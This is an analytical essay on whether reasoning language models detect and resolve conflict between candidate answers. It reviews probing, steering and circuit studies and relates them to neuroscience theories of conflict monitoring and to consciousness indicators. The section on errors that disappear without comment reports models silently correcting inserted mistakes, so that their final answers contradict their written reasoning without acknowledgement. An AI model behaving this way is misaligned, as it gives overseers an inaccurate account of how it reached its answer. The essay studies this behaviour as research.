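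Both Kang and colleagues and Long and colleagues found that models reflected more on easier problems. The models reached a first answer sooner on these problems and then went over it more often. This pattern is particularly hard to explain if uncertainty triggers the checks.

Training on solutions with many rechecks still improves models. Kang and colleagues cut solutions off after the first candidate answer, after the second, and so on up to the sixth, then trained models on each version with the same total number of tokens. The models that learned from six candidates scored 4.05 points higher than those that learned from one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3.

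### Reading correctness from hidden states

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used probes to test whether models have information about which of their answers are right. Without it, a model would have to check them all. They divided the written reasoning of six open models into pieces, each containing an intermediate answer, and labelled each answer right or wrong. They then trained a small classifier to predict the label from the last-layer hidden state at the end of each piece. In many cases a linear probe was enough.

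For an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's written reasoning, the AUC was 0.82 on grade-school word problems, 0.84 on the harder MATH problem set, and 0.67 on logic puzzles. For the largest Qwen-based model in the same family, the AUC was above 0.9 on AIME, though that test had only 25 problems. The probes were also well calibrated, meaning that answers given an 80 percent probability of being correct were right about 80 percent of the time. The average gap between predicted and actual accuracy was 1 to 14 percentage points.

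Some of this information is present before the model has written the answer. On MATH, a probe's accuracy rose from about 65 percent a tenth of the way through a piece to a peak of 79 percent. Accuracy is only a rough guide here, because about 77 percent of this model's answers on MATH were right. A probe on a Llama model without reasoning training did much worse, so training on long reasoning may strengthen the signal.

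Zhang and colleagues then stopped the 8-billion-parameter model as soon as the probe's score for an answer passed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the model used 24 percent fewer tokens on MATH, and its accuracy fell from 88.6 to 88.2 percent. With a threshold of 0.9, it used 19 percent fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. A simpler rule, stopping after a fixed number of answers, gave an accuracy of about 82.5 percent, compared with 87.4 percent using the probe at similar token savings.

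They conclude that models encode whether an answer is right but fail to make full use of this information. This seems right, because the model kept checking answers when its hidden state contained enough information to justify stopping. It might still use the information to some extent, since a model that made no use of it could waste even more tokens.

The probe may also partly measure how easy the problem is. Nearly all answers to an easy problem are right, so a probe that recognised easy problems would have a good AUC and would save tokens by letting the model stop early on them. Comparing right and wrong answers within the same solution would be a stricter test. Either way, the signal concerns a single answer. A model could have low confidence in 107 without representing any other number.

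### A circuit that checks the answer

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) traced how a model checks its answers in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 20, 14 and 40 can make 28 as 40 × 14 / 20. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on this puzzle with the method DeepSeek used for R1. After training, the model tried one combination after another in a fixed format, marking each failure with "not" and the target number, and the solution with "this works". The researchers could therefore examine the exact position where the model was about to write "not" or "this".

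Linear probes at this position separated successful attempts from failures with over 90 percent accuracy in most layers. Lee and colleagues used the probes to find vectors in the later feed-forward blocks that push the output towards words such as "success". Turning these vectors off made "this" less likely after a correct solution, but "this" usually remained the most likely word.

Disabling attention heads had a much larger effect. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 devoted at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the prompt when the model reached a correct solution. Lee and colleagues ranked these heads by how strongly their weights would activate the "success" vectors and disabled them one at a time. After they had disabled just three heads, all in layer 17, the model found the solution in nearly all of 300 test puzzles but marked it as wrong and went on searching. The "success"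 vectors also became much less active, with most of their activations falling to about zero or below.

So these heads bring in the target number, the later vectors respond when it matches the result, and the response helps the model write "this works" and stop. One part of the model uses a signal from another part about the model's own answer, and the behaviour depends on that signal. None of the conflict or entropy probes is supported by this kind of evidence.

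Disabling the three heads may only remove an input to the comparison and leave the comparison itself intact. The heads seem to carry the target number, and without it the model has nothing to compare its result with. The puzzle is also unusual because the prompt contains the number that the result must match. In most reasoning problems, a model has to check its work without being given a target.

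A general reasoning model seems to have backup mechanisms for checking its answers. Lee and colleagues disabled 351 of the 1,920 attention heads in a 14-billion-parameter R1 model. The model then usually marked a correct solution as wrong, but immediately wrote "Wait" and accepted it. They also found similar components in the Qwen model before its training on the puzzle. Disabling all 33 heads disrupted checking in that model too, while disabling the three heads had less effect. Training may therefore have concentrated a mechanism that already existed.

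### Directions that trigger backtracking

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for what makes an 8-billion-parameter R1 model write "wait". They averaged the model's layer 10 activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before it backtracked, then subtracted the average for the whole text. When they added the resulting direction to the model's activations, it wrote "wait" and "hmm" more often.

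They then ran the same texts through the original Llama model, from which DeepSeek had made the reasoning model, and calculated the direction from the original model's activations. Adding this direction made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as adding the one from its own activations. But neither direction made the original model backtrack. The original model evidently represents some property of the text that only the reasoning model uses for backtracking. So training connected an existing signal to a new behaviour, which is how readout could arise in a language model.

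It is unclear what property the direction represents. The direction does not simply raise the score of "wait". It is also active in much of the text where no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Even random noise made the model write "wait" somewhat more often. Ward and colleagues suspect that several such signals work together.

Confidence could be one of them. Cheng and colleagues interrupted their models after each stated answer, added a sentence asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 9, and calculated the average rating, weighting each digit by its probability. They obtained a confidence direction by subtracting the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings. Adding this direction just after a stated answer lowered the probability that the next word would begin a recheck by 22 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model, and subtracting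 it raised the probability by 36 to 42 points.

The effect lasted when Cheng and colleagues kept steering confidence. When they started at an answer in the middle of the reasoning, raising confidence shortened the rest by an average of 1,323 tokens and removed about four restatements of the answer. Lowering it added 2,511 tokens and about five restatements. These changes had little effect on accuracy, which is expected if most rechecks were unnecessary. But when they raised confidence slightly from the beginning, one model's AIME score fell from 80.8 to 75.8 percent, so some of the lost backtracking was probably useful.

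Steering shows what the confidence direction can do, but how much models rely on it is less certain. In two of the three models, the direction's strength without steering correlated with whether the model stopped after an answer (0.49 and 0.64). In the third, that correlation was zero, although a stronger direction was still associated with a lower probability of a backtracking word. Models also sometimes give up, writing that they have spent long enough on the problem and will go with their current answer.

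### Errors that disappear without comment

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put errors at the start of models' reasoning. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, of which she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The researchers began the reasoning of a 32-billion-parameter R1 model with the statement that 3 + 4 = 6 and let it continue. The model calculated that 10 eggs were left and that Janet earned $20. It then ended its reasoning and, without ever mentioning the error, wrote a final solution in which 3 + 4 was 7 and Janet earned $18, the right answer.

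On grade-school problems, three R1 models recovered from an error in their reasoning without comment in 55 to 78 percent of cases and corrected it openly in fewer than 6 percent. Qwen3-4B corrected the error openly in 42.7 percent of cases and recovered without comment in 20.1 percent. On harder competition problems, it corrected the error openly in 81.9 percent of cases.

Phan and colleagues call the silent recoveries hidden self-correction and attribute them to an internal mechanism that detects the error. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, because R1 models recovered in 69 to 72 percent of cases on problems rewritten with new numbers. To test whether the models ignore the faulty reasoning and solve the problem again, the researchers hid the question and left only the reasoning. The R1 models still recovered in 41 to 67 percent of cases.

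However, the reasoning repeats the numbers from the question. In the example with the question hidden, the model wrote that Janet uses 3 eggs for breakfast and 4 for muffins, added them and got 7. It could have done this by recalculating, without noticing that the earlier sum was wrong. The models recovered at least as often (67 to 80 percent) when the researchers ended the reasoning immediately after the error, so they did not need a long stretch of reasoning in which to detect it.

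Results for natural errors fit this simpler explanation. When the models' own reasoning was wrong on the original problems, the final answer was right in at most 11 percent of cases, a figure calculated from the published percentages. A model that starts again will rarely repeat someone else's mistake about 3 + 4, but if it misunderstood the problem the first time, it will probably do so again.

### The critique vector

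To find the supposed detection mechanism, Phan and colleagues compared two runs of each of 1,000 problems. In one, the reasoning was correct. In the other, it contained an inserted error but the final answer was still right. They averaged the activations over the tokens of the final answer and took the mean difference at each layer:

$$v = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_q \bigl(h_{\text{error}}(q) - h_{\text{correct}}(q)\bigr).$$

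They call $v$ the critique vector. The logit lens maps it to words such as "Nope" and "wrongly" in Qwen3-4B and "Wait" and "however" in the largest R1 model.

Adding the vector to Qwen3-4B's activations raised its accuracy on problems with inserted errors from 77 percent to nearly 90, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50. When models looked for the first mistake in someone else's solution, adding the vector raised accuracy by about 2 points in all four models, and subtracting it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4 points. Steering with the input vector for the word "wrong" had no consistent effect. The benefit was small on ordinary problems. Some AIME scores rose by 3.3 points, or one problem out of 30, and one model lost a point on the grade-school set.

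The vector therefore influences how models deal with errors, but it may not represent that a model has detected one. Only one of the two sets of runs contains faulty reasoning, and the final answers in that set also contradict the reasoning. Phan and colleagues tried to separate these two differences by applying a probe, trained on the same sets, to runs in which the model had *not* recovered. It classified 64 to 68 percent of them as recoveries, which they regard as close to chance, compared with about 99 percent of the real recoveries. But the probe separates correct from faulty reasoning almost perfectly, so it must be responding to the faulty reasoning itself in about two-thirds of these failures.

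A new probe, trained only on runs with inserted errors, distinguished recoveries from failures with AUCs of 0.89 to 0.99 on grade-school problems. However, it uses activations from the final answer, where the model has already written 7 or 6. The probe could be detecting that the new text disagrees with the old, after the correction.

When the model reaches "3 + 4 =" for the second time, doing the arithmetic gives 7, but copying the earlier text gives 6. This is similar to the case where memory and the prompt give different capitals of France. The critique vector would be a good candidate for a conflict signal if it were strongest when 6 and 7 had similar probabilities, but nobody seems to have measured this.

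### Changing an answer without writing

Some models reason without words. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model, passes its hidden state through the same four layers repeatedly before it writes a token. Because its developers trained it with varying numbers of passes, researchers can stop it after any pass and obtain a proper answer. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) obtained an answer after each of 30 passes on 260 multiple-choice questions, with the four options in 25 different orders.

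Asked what starfish are classified as, Huginn first spread its probability over the options, then favoured "fish", and finally switched to "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a change of answer when one option led for at least three passes and another later took over for at least three and won. This happened in 32 percent of cases. In 72 percent of the changes, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. (They compare this with a chance level of 25 percent, but the abandoned answers they list are all wrong options, of which there are three, so a third is a fairer comparison.)

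Accuracy was 34 percent higher in cases with a change than in cases without one. The probabilities took 54 percent more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated.

Competition between answers is easier to observe here than in written reasoning, and a habit of writing "wait" cannot explain the changes in the leading answer. Cui and Ye interpret these changes as the ability to detect an error and recover from it. But the leading answer can also change without error detection if support for the superficially similar option arrives first, as in the diffusion model of the Stroop task. Only 52 percent of the changes ended at the right answer, so many replaced one error with another.

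### What triggers a correction

At least three things could trigger self-correction in a reasoning model: competition between two answers, a sign that the current answer is wrong, and a learned habit of checking.

If competition between answers triggers rechecking, models should recheck most when two answers are nearly equally likely, and a rival answer should often appear in the text. The evidence for this is weak. Most solutions contain only one answer, and rechecks are more frequent on easier problems. Cheng and colleagues also measured the entropy of the sentences in which models stated an answer and found no significant relationship with whether the models stopped. This result is not decisive, because sentence entropy, like the entropy of forking tokens such as "wait", can reflect variation in wording.

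Competition might be a good trigger even if models don't use it. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro asked their models to reconsider and compared the effect on solutions with high and low token entropy. Reconsidering high-entropy solutions improved accuracy by 8.41 points on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Changes of strategy that the models made unprompted did not become reliably helpful when entropy was high. (A solution can have high entropy partly through an unlucky choice of words, so a second attempt might do better even without the request to reconsider.)

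A signal of error should make models recheck wrong answers more than right ones. The Countdown circuit does this by keeping the model searching when a result doesn't match the target. The correctness probes show that general reasoning models contain suitable information, and the confidence direction shows that related information can affect backtracking. But such a signal doesn't fully control rechecking, because models repeatedly recheck right answers even when a probe on their hidden states indicates that they could stop.

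If models recheck their work out of habit, they should do so often, even on easy problems, and seldom change anything. Measurements show this pattern. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) shows that developers can also teach backtracking directly. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to find a path through a graph when it could see only the next possible moves. A program recorded which attempts had reached a dead end and turned them into examples of going back to an earlier point. The share of puzzles the trained model solved was 72.7 percentage points higher than that of a model trained only on successful paths. In this task the environment reveals each dead end in the text, so the model needs no internal signal to detect that it has failed.

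Habit alone can't explain why confidence steering works so well. The data fit better with models checking by default but stopping sooner when confidence is high. The recheck then determines whether the model corrects its answer. If the model wrote 6 for 3 + 4 and gets 7 when it recalculates, it has two incompatible answers instead of one. On this view, competition between answers would usually result from the recheck rather than cause it. The competition could still influence which answer the model keeps. Conflict theory similarly explains the brain's response to errors by an overlap between the wrong response and the right one.

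### How written reasoning carries a signal forward

Writing "wait" matters because, at each position in a transformer, information moves only upwards through the layers. Attention lets a later position use information from earlier ones, but layer 20 can use only what those positions had computed by the end of layer 19. A signal that first appears in layer 40 can therefore reach the lower layers only indirectly, by influencing the model to write a token such as "wait", which is then processed from the first layer.

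The model can get around this by writing the signal down. If the activity in layer 40 makes the model write "wait", that word is part of the first layer's input when the model computes the next token, so every layer can respond to it. In the Countdown puzzle, writing "this works" likewise makes the result of the comparison available to every layer, so the model can finish without repeating the comparison.

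Experiments confirm that the written words themselves affect what the model writes next. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a model's final statement of its answer with a hesitant one, the probability of a backtracking word rose by about 30 percentage points. When Phan and colleagues placed a single "Wait" after the errors they had inserted, the largest R1 model's rate of silent recovery on grade-school problems fell from 74 to 30 percent. They attribute the drop to the model correcting more of the errors openly.

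The word "wait" carries little information, though. If the model gives it a 40 percent probability, the model writes either "wait" or some other word, and the text doesn't show how close the choice was. The word also doesn't specify what is wrong. In one example from Phan and colleagues, the R1 model continued from "Wait" by writing that something didn't seem right, then repeated that Janet uses 6 eggs and arrived at $20 again.

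Written reasoning can carry errors forward just as well as doubts. The false sum 3 + 4 = 6 led to 10 eggs and then $20, because each step used the previous result unchecked.

### Self-correction and the five conditions

The evidence for competition between answers is clear in Huginn, where one option overtakes another from pass to pass. Competition is plausible when a recheck produces a second result. During most rechecks in written reasoning, only one answer appears, and nobody has shown that a competing, unwritten answer is active in the model at the same time.

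Models have signals of correctness and confidence, but the theory's second condition requires a signal that tracks how strongly answers compete. Confidence can be high even when competition is strong. For example, a model that has just calculated both 6 and 7 has two strong candidates, but may still have good reason to trust the 7.

The evidence for readout and dependence is stronger in reasoning models than anywhere else in research on language models, provided the signal is correctness. In the Countdown model, later components respond to whether a result matches the target, and disabling three attention heads stops the model from accepting its own solutions. Confidence steering experiments suggest the same for general reasoning models, but they don't establish how much these models use the signal without steering.

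Reasoning models only partly meet the adjustment criterion. A model that is uncertain about its answer uses more computation on the problem, which gives it another chance to find the error. But no experiment has tested whether, during the recheck, it also shifts its attention towards the relevant information and away from a misleading answer, as the flanker network does after conflict.

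## What separates a conflict signal from a conflict monitor

"Conflict monitoring" can mean at least three things, so researchers could agree on every measurement of a language model and still disagree about whether it monitors conflict. The loose reading requires only that some state inside the system varies with conflict. The functional reading also requires the system to use that state to adjust control. The strict reading requires a distinct monitor that responds to many kinds of conflict and feeds a separate controller.

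A heating system can illustrate the three readings, with temperature in place of conflict. A wall thermometer varies with the temperature, but the room would warm up and cool down in the same way without it. A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on at 17 and off at 20. In an old thermostat, a metal strip bends as it cools and closes the switch, so the same part senses the temperature and controls the heating. In a modern system, one unit may collect temperatures from every room and send the result to the boiler's controls. The thermometer satisfies the loose reading, the metal strip satisfies the functional one, and only the modern system satisfies the strict one.

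### The case for each reading

The loose reading matches a common way of talking about representation. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a concept under which any internal state that carries information about something represents it, whether or not the information affects behaviour. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) reports the philosopher Harding's argument that probing experiments on language models fit this informational approach. Much of the evidence on the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) fits it too. Brain scans show only that activity rises with conflict, so one could reasonably object to holding language models to a higher standard.

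Defining a conflict monitor as any signal that varies with competition between answers is too loose. The probability of a model's second most likely answer varies this way, so every model that assigns substantial probability to two answers would count as monitoring conflict.

The functional reading fits the purpose of the 2001 theory better. Botvinick and colleagues wanted to explain what makes control increase when a task demands it, and a signal with no effect on control can't explain that. They wrote that conflict monitoring "serves to translate the occurrence of conflict into compensatory adjustments in control".

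Harding's criteria for representation help make this reading more precise. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) paraphrases them as follows: an activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses this information to perform its task, and the activation can misrepresent the property. A thermostat meets all three criteria. It can misrepresent the temperature, for example, when a candle held under its sensor turns off the heating in a cold room. A conflict monitor should be able to make the same kind of mistake. If something raises its signal when only one answer is active, control should still increase.

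A conflict signal counts as conflict monitoring only if the system uses it for control. *Representation in large language models* (2025) cites the philosopher Ramsey's complaint that machine-learning researchers apply "representation" to almost anything that lies causally between a network's input and output, which makes the word nearly empty. A conflict signal could also have a definite use unrelated to control. Botvinick and colleagues, who measure conflict as energy, mention a model of reading in which energy was higher for made-up words than for real ones. Borowsky and Masson, who created the model, proposed that people might use energy to judge whether a word is familiar, which would not be conflict monitoring.

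The strict reading also has support in the literature. Botvinick and colleagues describe a system that evaluates conflict and passes the information to the centres responsible for control. Badre discusses everyday slips, including one in which a person was about to pour tea into an open tomato can but stopped just in time. Psychologists have inferred from such observations that monitoring is separate, "at some level", from forming intentions and carrying them out.

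A general monitor would also be useful in practice because it could respond to new kinds of conflict. Soar, an AI architecture from the 1980s, has a similar mechanism. It solves problems by applying rules, and when it selects incompatible rules at the same time, the impasse triggers further problem-solving.

### What the theory and the human evidence support

The theory requires less than the strict reading does. Botvinick and colleagues suggest that much of the conflict detection could happen in the regions where the conflict occurs, with the ACC receiving only the result. The signal might indicate only that there is conflict somewhere. It could also come from many specialised units, each sensitive to conflict within one set of responses. The theory allows for such a collection of units, even though it would not be a general monitor.

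The theory also allows different ways of measuring conflict. Botvinick and colleagues discuss one alternative, from Schneider and Detweiler, in which a module adds the vectors it receives and treats a short sum as a sign of conflict. Two vectors of length 1 have a sum of length 2 if they point in the same direction, about 1.4 if they are at right angles, and 0 if they are opposite.

A transformer also adds vectors together, and LayerNorm calculates something close to the length of the sum. This length would be a poor measure of conflict between two answers because the sum contains a lot of other information. LayerNorm uses the length only to rescale the vector to a standard size, which doesn't favour relevant information. So even if the length did carry a conflict signal, using it this way would not be conflict monitoring.

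The human evidence probably would not pass the strict test. Brain scans provide fairly good evidence for a distinct monitor, since they separate activity in the ACC from activity in the prefrontal region that seems to apply control. The evidence for a general monitor is mixed, because some of the brain's conflict signals are specific to a task and others to a type of conflict.

Some evidence suggests that the monitor feeds a controller. Botvinick and colleagues note that electrical stimulation of the ACC in rats triggers bursts of activity in a brainstem area that probably helps to regulate attention. Badre describes a loop in people in which competition between responses drives activity in the medial frontal cortex, which includes the ACC. This activity acts through the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, to raise the amount of evidence a person needs before responding.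 This makes people more cautious and gives information more time to accumulate, but it doesn't directly favour the relevant information. Part of the support for this loop comes from recordings of patients undergoing brain stimulation.

Some adjustments may not involve a general monitor. According to another theory that Badre reviews, people store the control settings they used for an item along with their memory of it. Someone who has had to concentrate to name the ink color of the word RED printed in green may automatically concentrate more when the same item appears again. Experiments support this theory by showing that interference decreases for items that usually appear in incongruent trials, regardless of how common incongruent trials are in the task as a whole.

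Language models should not have to pass a test that people have not clearly passed. The functional reading fits the theory best, and the five conditions are based on it. It keeps one requirement of the strict reading, that the signal be distinct enough from the answers for an experiment to change one without the other. The signal doesn't need its own location, and it doesn't have to be general.

### Settling a competition without measuring it

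A language model's choice between two answers can depend on how close they are without any part of the model measuring that closeness. Similarly, a warm room loses heat faster when it is colder outside, although nothing in the walls measures the temperature difference.

Suppose that only two answers are possible, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and that $L$ is the lead of the first answer's score over the second's. With the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, the effect of a small change in the lead is

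$$\frac{dp}{dL} = p(1-p).$$

The right-hand side is the energy of the pair, calculated from probabilities with a weight of −1. Any small change in the scores therefore shifts the probabilities in proportion to the conflict, whether or not the model has a monitor.

Close competition between answers strengthens every influence equally, whether it is an instruction or a misleading passage. This sensitivity isn't control, because control should favour the instruction.

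A monitor would change the size of the instruction's contribution. Let $d$ be the lead without the instruction and $u$ the number of points the instruction adds. If the model only settles the competition, the final lead is $d+u$, and $u$ is the same however close the answers are. If the model monitors conflict, $u$ increases with the conflict $E$:

$$L = d + u(E).$$

Researchers should measure an instruction's effect on the scores as well as on the final answers. If the instruction adds 2 points whether conflict is low or high, there is no sign of monitoring, but if it adds 2 points when conflict is low and 3 when conflict is high, something is adjusting the instruction's influence.

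The model could still be responding to surprise or to a different kind of question. A test would be to raise the suspected conflict signal on a question where only one answer is active, like holding a candle under the thermostat. If $u$ increases, the model is using the signal. A model that only settles competitions between answers has no separate signal to raise, so it has no measure of competition that could be inaccurate.

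Settling also has no effect on the next question, whereas a monitor can keep control high for some time after a conflict, as in the 2001 simulations. But a lasting effect in a language model doesn't prove monitoring, because the model's earlier answers can stay in its context and serve as examples for later ones.

### Feedback in a network that runs one way

In the flanker simulation, the conflict signal returns to the attention units and changes what they do on the next trial. Within a single pass, a transformer's later layers can't feed back to earlier ones, so a conflict signal can influence control only in later layers or at later tokens.

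If the signal appears in layer 20 of a 48-layer model, the attention heads in the remaining 28 layers could respond by drawing more information from the instruction and less from a misleading passage. But if the competition develops only from layer 40 on, as it did in the model trained on contradictory biographies, at most eight layers are left to respond, and none are left if the monitor reads the final probabilities.

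Every layer of a standard transformer also has its own weights, so the layers above the monitor could not reuse a control process from the lower layers and would need their own. *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious* (Simon and Long, 2023) discusses a related problem with global workspace theory, which explains consciousness by the sharing of information among specialised modules. Whether a transformer fits that theory depends partly on whether a module can extend over several layers. A control process that extended over many layers could receive a conflict signal halfway through and act on it in the remaining layers.

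A change in a transformer's attention would count as a control adjustment only if it favoured goal-relevant information and depended on the conflict signal. Attention heads gather information for every token, easy or hard. Butlin and colleagues point out that attention in transformers is only loosely connected to attention in neuroscience, which many researchers attribute to feedback from higher brain regions.

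The signal can affect more of the model's computation at later tokens, where higher layers can use it directly and lower layers can respond to a word, such as "wait", that the signal caused the model to write. This delay does not rule out monitoring, since control in the 2001 simulations also changed only after the trial ended. An experiment in which the model answers with a single token could therefore miss monitoring that takes effect later.

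Researchers could test whether the word or the hidden states carry the signal by changing each separately. They could replace "wait" with a neutral word but leave the stored states from earlier positions unchanged. If the model still gives more weight to the instruction, the hidden states carry the signal. If the adjustment disappears, and a "wait" that the researchers insert produces it just as well, the word carries the signal. The second result would still be compatible with monitoring on the functional reading if the model writes the word because of conflict. Similarly, a person who writes a note to check a figure and later acts on it has used a signal that was outside the brain for a while.

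### Effects that training did not select

A wooden door may swell in warm weather and jam shut, which keeps heat in the room. The door responds to the temperature and affects it, but it isn't part of the heating system, because nobody installed it for that purpose. A signal in a language model could likewise affect control by accident.

Philosophers have dealt with a similar problem in explaining what mental states represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses a brain state that normally occurs when someone sees a dog but sometimes occurs when they see a horse in poor light. If the state simply represented whatever causes it, it would represent "a dog or a badly lit horse" and could never be wrong. One solution is that what a state represents depends on how it has helped guide successful behaviour in the past and on the later processes that use it.

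The same problem arises for the middle-layer signal that conflict probes detect, which may respond to contradictions, false statements and awkward text. If training strengthened the connections from this signal to later layers because they helped the model deal with contradictions, that is a good reason to say that the signal represents contradiction and that its response to awkward text is a false alarm. If no later process uses the signal, there is little basis for saying that it represents contradiction rather than falsehood or awkwardness.

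Steering experiments alone can't answer this question, because strong steering can affect the output through connections the model doesn't ordinarily use. Versions of the model saved during training would provide better evidence. Researchers could test whether the connection between the signal and control strengthens as the model gets better at resolving conflicts. They could also remove the connection, resume training and see whether it comes back. If removing it doesn't harm performance on text like the model's training data, the connection is probably a by-product.

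Training only needs to shape how the model uses the signal, which can exist before that training. For example, a direction in the original Llama model caused backtracking only in the reasoning model built from it.

This history is best treated as evidence of what a signal does in ordinary use, not as part of the definition of monitoring. Two networks with identical weights work the same way, even if one got them through training and the other by chance. A definition that depended on history would also be hard to combine with computational functionalism, the working assumption of Butlin and colleagues that consciousness depends only on performing the right computations. They avoid indicators that refer to a system's surroundings because two systems could perform the same computations in different surroundings, and the same argument applies to different histories.

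### Competing answers and competing goals

Evidence of conflict monitoring could bear on two of the consciousness indicators that Butlin and colleagues propose. One is updating beliefs in line with metacognitive monitoring, which they derive from higher-order theories. The other is agency, especially when it includes responding flexibly to competing goals. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), a later paper from the same group, describes such indicators as a way to inform confidence that a particular system is conscious, which is much weaker than a test.

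Even this modest use requires an estimate we can't check. *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, a commentary on the method, expresses the effect of an indicator as a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the indicator is in a conscious AI system than in one that isn't conscious. If the odds of consciousness were 1 to 99 and the ratio were 3, finding the indicator would raise the probability from 1 percent to about 3 percent. To check the ratio, we would need AI systems that we already knew to be conscious or not, and we have none.

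The metacognitive indicator comes from a theory in which the brain monitors whether activity in its perceptual systems is reliable or just noise. Conflict between answers can be a sign of unreliability, but it isn't the same thing. A model may have a reliable memory of Paris as the capital of France, and a prompt that names New York can still produce a strong competing answer.

The agency indicator concerns competing goals. Butlin and colleagues give the example of an animal whose preferences change with its bodily needs, so it has to weigh one kind of need against another. They suggest this may require a central system and perhaps a "common currency" for comparing goals. They also require an agent to learn from feedback, which excludes an ordinary thermostat even though it monitors temperature and acts on the result.

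A system can choose between "Paris" and "New York" as answers to one question with the single goal of answering correctly. But goals can also compete when they lead to the same answer. Botvinick and colleagues discuss studies in which the ACC was more active when people named the ink colour of the word RED printed in red than when the stimulus wasn't a colour word. Reading the word and naming its colour both lead to the response "red". The suggested explanation is that the word draws people towards reading it, so the two tasks still compete.

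Butlin and colleagues state that the first half of the metacognitive indicator, agency guided by a general system for forming beliefs and selecting actions, entails the agency indicator. But evidence of conflict monitoring mainly concerns the second half, which is about updating beliefs. A system can meet the agency indicator without responding flexibly to competing goals, though such flexibility strengthens the case.

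One reply is that competing answers can serve competing aims. Developers train chatbots both to give accurate answers and to follow instructions. If a user tells a model to treat the user's input as authoritative and then states that the capital of France is New York, the accurate answer is "Paris", but following the instruction means answering "New York". Resolving the competition between these answers therefore also determines which aim prevails.

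This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to every conflict between a prompt and stored knowledge. If two equally trustworthy passages give different dates for the same event, accuracy is the only goal involved. Even in the example about France, the model may just add up support for the two cities without representing accuracy or obedience as a goal.

To test for competing goals, researchers could keep the answers and their supporting evidence the same and change how much each goal matters. For example, a user could ask the model to leave the same false figure unchanged in a short story and in instructions for a medicine. A model that weighs accuracy against obedience should resist the request more for the medicine. The test should cover many combinations of stakes and instructions, including new ones, because a model could have learned a fixed rule about medical questions.
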